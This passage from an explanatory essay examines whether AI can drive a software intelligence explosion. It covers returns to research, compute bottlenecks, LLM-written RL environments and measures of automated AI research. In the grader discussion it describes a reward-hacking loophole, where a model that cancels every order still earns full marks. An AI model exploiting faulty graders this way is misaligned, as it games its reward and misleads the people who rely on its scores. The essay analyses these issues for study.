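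Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research was beginning. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who becomes excellent at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice. Most people would expect a better career from a student who did well after only 100 hours. He also suspected that laboratories choose RL environments with public tests in mind, which would explain why models score so well on the tests and then disappoint at work. Sutskever now runs Safe Superintelligence, which he founded in 2024. The company has much less compute than the largest laboratories, so its appeal to investors depends on his being right that ideas are now scarcer than compute.

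Andrej Karpathy, another former OpenAI researcher, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He listed continual learning among the missing abilities and harshly criticized how little RL learns from a long attempt. Two months later, in a review of the year quoted by Barber and Denain, he credited training on many checkable tasks with producing strategies "that look like 'reasoning' to humans". These statements are compatible, because an inefficient algorithm can achieve a lot with enough good tasks even if a better one could do the same with far fewer. Karpathy was running an education company at the time, so he had less to gain from either answer than the others did.

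Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, doesn't believe language models can become human-level learners. He wants systems to learn how the world works from video and other sensor data. They would predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of every detail, and plan with those predictions. This requires both new data and a new learning objective, so his view falls on both sides of the question. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and now has a company that depends on this view, but he had set out the main ideas in 2022, so the company isn't the reason he holds them.

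Sutskever, Karpathy and Hassabis all think that something is missing from how models learn, but none of them concludes that practice on graded tasks is useless. Amodei doesn't deny that people learn more efficiently than models. The main question is whether skills will start to transfer widely as the range of tasks grows. Zeng and colleagues found that small models transfer skills more after training on more kinds of puzzle, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how far this continues in a frontier model.

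### Companies that bet on new methods

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence, raised about $1 billion in early 2026 to build his kind of world model. David Silver left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which also raised about $1 billion. It aims to build a system that learns mainly from its own experience, as he and Sutton had proposed. Sara Hooker, previously head of research at the AI company Cohere, co-founded Adaption Labs in 2025 to build models that keep adapting after release without expensive retraining. Adaption Labs raised much less.

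Each of the two larger rounds is about what Anthropic discussed spending on environments in a year, and about a twelfth of what it now spends annually on training, research and internal use. The investors don't have to believe that a new method is likely, because a company valued at $4 billion is worth the price if it has a 4% chance of growing to $100 billion, even if it is otherwise worthless. The same investor could sensibly also buy shares in an environment supplier, which already has customers but could lose most of its market if someone built a much more sample-efficient learner.

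## Whether AI can make its own algorithms and environments, and how compute limits it

A shortage of algorithms or environments matters less to a singularity forecast if AI can make the missing ones itself. Language models can already write simple practice environments for about a dollar each, and they have found small improvements to the code that trains them. Whether such work could keep accelerating progress depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how much compute is needed to find them.

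### A loop that speeds up or dies out

A *software intelligence explosion* is a period in which AI systems doing AI research make faster and faster progress, with no growth in hardware. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the mechanism. Once AI can do everything human AI researchers do, a laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which produces better software. Diminishing returns work against this, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first.

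The parameter r, the returns to research, measures which force is stronger. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, software becomes 2^r times as efficient. Suppose AI researchers need a year for one such doubling. If r is 1.2, software becomes 2.3 times as efficient, so the same chips can run 2.3 times as many researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about 10.5 months. If r is 0.8, the chips can run only 1.7 times as many researchers, and the next doubling takes nearly 14 months.

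Progress therefore accelerates at fixed compute if r is above 1, though not necessarily very fast. Ten doublings would take nearly six years with an r of 1.2 and just under two years with an r of 2.

Economists estimate r by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts these at 0.92 and 0.86 a year in natural logarithms, which means that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio is 1.07. Other estimates come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, from Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, and from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho:

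| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The central estimates lie on both sides of 1, and most of the ranges include it. The inputs are rough too. Ho and Whitfill's estimates in the table use the number of published papers to measure research effort, which misses ideas from other fields. For example, the residual connections in language models owe a lot to work on computer vision.

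The growth rate of efficiency is an even bigger problem, because historical estimates of it are disputed, and an estimate of r can't be more reliable than the estimate of software progress behind it. If research effort grows at Tadepalli's rate, software progress of 3× a year gives an r of 1.3, Anson Ho's guess of 10× gives 2.7, and Whitfill's most severe correction, 1.13×, gives 0.14.

### When researchers need chips for experiments

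Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. A common way to include this is a production function with two inputs, experiment compute K and research labour L. With equal weights, it is:

research output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose K and L both start at 1 and a laboratory gets ten times as much research labour with no extra compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L, and output rises 3.2-fold. If σ is 0.5, output is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and it can't go above 2 however many researchers the laboratory adds.

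The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson, gives an example with ρ = −0.2, or σ of about 0.83. In that case, unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. A laboratory could make decades of progress in a year before reaching that ceiling.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek behaved between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If compute can easily replace people, laboratories should have responded by using much more of it per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, well above 1.

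Their second specification counts experiments instead of raw compute, on the assumption that useful experiments must get larger as the largest models do. The resulting estimate is −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The same data can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper, wages stay the same, the largest training runs grow a hundredfold, and laboratories spend a rising share of their budgets on compute. Laboratories then seem to be replacing people with compute, because they spend a larger share on it as its price falls. But an experiment at one hundredth of the scale of the largest run now costs ten times as much. If laboratories spend a larger share on experiments even though each one costs more,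 they seem unable to do without experiments.

The data aren't enough to determine which specification is right, because there are only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. If the true ratio was constant, assuming the wrong value wouldn't matter, but if it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, slightly below 1, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently.

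If σ is above 1, the ordinary threshold for r applies. If σ is exactly 1, r must first be multiplied by labour's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of that spending, so they cut every estimate of r to a third of its value, which lowers even their highest central estimate from 1.89 to 0.63. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu find that an explosion requires progress to accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they consider implausible.

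Forethought responds that better software also reduces the compute needed for experiments. If training becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips, so both inputs grow. This helps if researchers can learn what they need from models of a given quality, but not if every experiment has to use nearly as many chips as the largest run, because the number of such experiments stays the same.

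AI systems might also learn more than people do from small experiments. If a laboratory can predict the result of a full-size run from one a thousandth of the size, it can test a thousand times as many ideas. In Allen-Zhu's work on Canon layers, for example, small artificial tests revealed a gain that also appeared in much larger networks. But Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale and fail at large scale. To remove the compute bottleneck, AI systems would have to become better than people at predicting which ideas will work at large scale, and keep improving.

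Training time is a separate obstacle. A new model may take months to train, no matter how many AI researchers are available. Forethought points out that more efficient training can shorten these runs, but a laboratory that uses an efficiency gain to finish sooner can't also use all of it to train a better model.

### Gains that need ever larger training runs

Some ideas help only in large models, even if researchers could test every idea with little compute. Anson Ho makes this point in his Epoch AI essay, citing Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute. If much of past software progress came from using a few such inventions at larger scale, existing estimates of r overstate the contribution of research effort, and a large number of AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips wouldn't get the same gains.

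Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme version of the problem:

capability = min(A, T) × T

A is the quality of the algorithm and T is training compute. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, to 1,000, adds nothing until the laboratory gets more compute.

They also offer the reply that laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. An algorithm useful only with a million times today's compute would have been impossible to test and would have had no commercial value. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. That's plausible, but nobody knows how much they would find.

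Ho suggests that a software intelligence explosion might happen "just by building better RL environments", since an environment doesn't obviously need a larger pretraining run to be useful. But he adds that gains from better data may also depend on scale. Training on environments also uses compute. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu estimate that the compute for one graded task could cost $2,400, which developers would still have to pay if the tasks themselves were free.

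Ho and Whitfill wrote in 2025 that they would consider an explosion less likely if most software progress came from better data. This is compatible with Ho's later suggestion, which seems to point the opposite way, because it matters who can make the data. If better data depends on human experts, AI that is good only at inventing algorithms is working on the less important input. But the experts stop being a limit if AI can make the data as well. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering web text is probably a one-time gain, while AI may be able to help produce more and more post-training data.

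Ho guesses that compute bottlenecks will prevent a runaway acceleration. He still gives about a 15% chance that software will improve by a factor of 100,000 within a year of automation.

### Environments written by language models

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, tested how much of the work of building environments a language model can take over. Their system works in several steps:

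1. A language model reads existing collections of tasks and works out what kind of system each task would need, such as an online shop's order database.
2. It plans the system's data, rules and tools, then writes them as a Python program.
3. One model tries out the tools, including with requests that should fail, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another reads the code and the results and judges whether the tool behaved correctly. The software discards an environment if fewer than 85% of 100 tests pass.
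4. A model fills the environment with data and writes a challenging task.
5. It breaks the task into a checklist and writes a small program to check each item at the end of an attempt. The reward is the share of checks that pass.

These checks test only the final state of the database, so the route the model took doesn't affect its score. For example, it can look up a customer before or after the order and still get full marks.

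The system produced 191 environments, averaging about 19 tools each, and around 7,000 tasks. Model fees were about $1 per environment and 6 cents per task, or roughly $640 in total, not counting rejected attempts. At $200 per task, the lowest price that Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned, 7,000 tasks would cost $1.4 million. The generated tasks are surely simpler and less carefully tested than the ones laboratories buy, so a laboratory could save the difference only if the generated tasks were good enough.

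Song and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on the collection, first to imitate a larger model's attempts in some of the environments and then with RL in others. Its scores on three tests of multi-step software tool use rose from 29 to 42, from 38 to 45 and from 60 to 73.

Much of this improvement came from imitating the larger model, so it partly reflects that model's skill. The gain from RL alone is a better measure of the environments' value. RL raised the 8-billion-weight model's score on the first test from 29 to 38, but a model with 1.7 billion weights gained only about two points. Song and colleagues think weaker models explore less well and are more easily misled by unreliable rewards.

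Two other results bear on whether models learn general skills from generated environments. Training a smaller model on the half of the environments most similar to the first test helped about as much as training it on the least similar half. Adding environments also kept raising the model's scores, although the largest rise came from the first 20. But both results come from imitation, and all the environments are business-like programs written in much the same way, so the results are weak evidence about transfer to a restaurant or a laboratory.

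The graders are the weakest part. Language models write both the tasks and the programs that determine whether an attempt succeeded. If the task is to cancel one late order, and the grader checks only that this order is cancelled, a model that cancels every order in the shop gets full marks. Song and colleagues show that stronger models get higher scores from these graders. This is some evidence that the graders work, but stronger models could still score higher if a fair number of the graders were faulty.

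Small grading error rates matter most on hard tasks. In the earlier bug-repair example, 2 attempts in 64 succeed. If the grader wrongly accepts 3% of the 62 failures, it adds about two false successes, so about half of the attempts that RL reinforces are wrong. Human suppliers struggle with loopholes too, but they can ask a second expert to solve the task, while a model checking work like its own may repeat the same misunderstanding.

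### Algorithms found by automated search

A language model can also search for better algorithms. The model proposes a change to a program, an automatic test scores the result, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, released in 2025, works this way. Whitfill and Wu cite it as an early example of AI improving AI, because it found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%.

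If software progress is 3× a year, the field gains 1% about every three days, so this gain was useful but small. DiscoRL used a different kind of search to find a whole update rule for game-playing agents.

Spending more on search doesn't necessarily bring much more improvement. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Contributors to the contest estimated that each 1% of speedup costs about $2,500 in human labour, and the returns to human work fell off much more slowly. The result for the agents comes from a single run, so another run or a newer model could do considerably better.

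The parts of training that are easiest to test may also have little room for improvement. If a program uses a chip at half its maximum speed, that part can be made at most twice as fast. A similar limit appears when AI can improve only one of two necessary steps. Suppose each step uses half of the compute. If AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls to 50.5% of the original, a gain of just under twofold. Cunningham and colleagues expect such unevenness to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then is held back by the part that AI can't improve.

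Research without a simple score is harder still. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies with contrasting results. In 2025, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto found that research ideas from language models were rated highly compared with people's ideas. But a good rating doesn't show that an idea will work. In 2026, Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra studied four attempts at autonomous research and found weaknesses both in research taste (the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing) and in carrying out the ideas. Four attempts is a small sample, but the weakness in taste matches the failures of judgement that METR and Anthropic found in newer models.

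### Measuring how strong the loop is

Laboratories now publish their own measures of automated research. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, with people supervising. Tadepalli explains that Anthropic's staff divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the time people spend on it, and used the company's own models to rate how far AI has automated it. Anthropic publishes only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

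OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

A quarter of the work is a large share, but it doesn't measure how much faster development gets. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that evaluations like these measure parts of the loop without identifying how much a better AI researcher speeds up the next round of development. If Claude takes over a task that took people an afternoon, and the project then waits three weeks for an experiment to finish, the automated share rises but the project hardly gets faster.

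Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate the missing number. They measure capability on Epoch's combined index of benchmark scores, and ask how much more research a laboratory gets done when its model improves by one point. In their model, acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × gain in research per point × 6.5 > 1

A model gains 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because both software efficiency and research inputs grew about threefold a year. The threshold is then 1 / 6.5, or about 15% more research per point.

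To estimate the actual gain, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when studies hadn't clearly shown any benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so the loop falls short of the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, or only 2% to 4% per point over the same 16 points.

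The conclusion still depends on the rate of software progress. If Ho's 10× a year is right and research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%. Anthropic's fourfold gain would then be enough. But OpenAI says the share of its research compute used to run coding models grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing much faster than threefold as a result, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher.

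The 9% is also an average over more than a year. The most recent points probably helped more than the earlier ones, since a model that can finish a whole experiment is much more useful than one that completes lines of code. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger.

Tadepalli's paper, from late October 2026, separates two kinds of improvement. *Efficiency* is how much research a given amount of compute can do on tasks AI already handles, and the r of 1.07 in the table is the return on efficiency. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Both have to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do, and if only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks.

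Tadepalli estimates capability by combining METR's time horizons with the lengths of the tasks in METR's tests. By this calculation, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The estimated return on capability is 3.45, far above the threshold of 1, so efficiency looks like the tighter limit.

That result may be too favourable. METR chose its tasks to test AI models, so the mix of short and long ones may not match the mix in a research laboratory. A model that can program for days may still be unable to judge whether an idea is worth pursuing, even if a person could do so in ten minutes. If such tasks are common, the human share of the work will shrink more slowly than the horizon suggests.

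When Tadepalli varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. The simulations leave out experiment compute and training compute, and the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome.

Hardware won't stay fixed in practice. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, so a loop that includes this spending could be stronger than the software loop alone. It would also be slower, because data centres take time to build.

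Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish acceleration in AI research from acceleration in everything else. A system might improve quickly at optimising training code, where a program can score every attempt, but slowly at work that depends on scarce data or human judgement. AI research could then accelerate as in a singularity without producing a general learner. But the same system might find an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and can update the system's weights during use, which could help it learn the other kinds of work.
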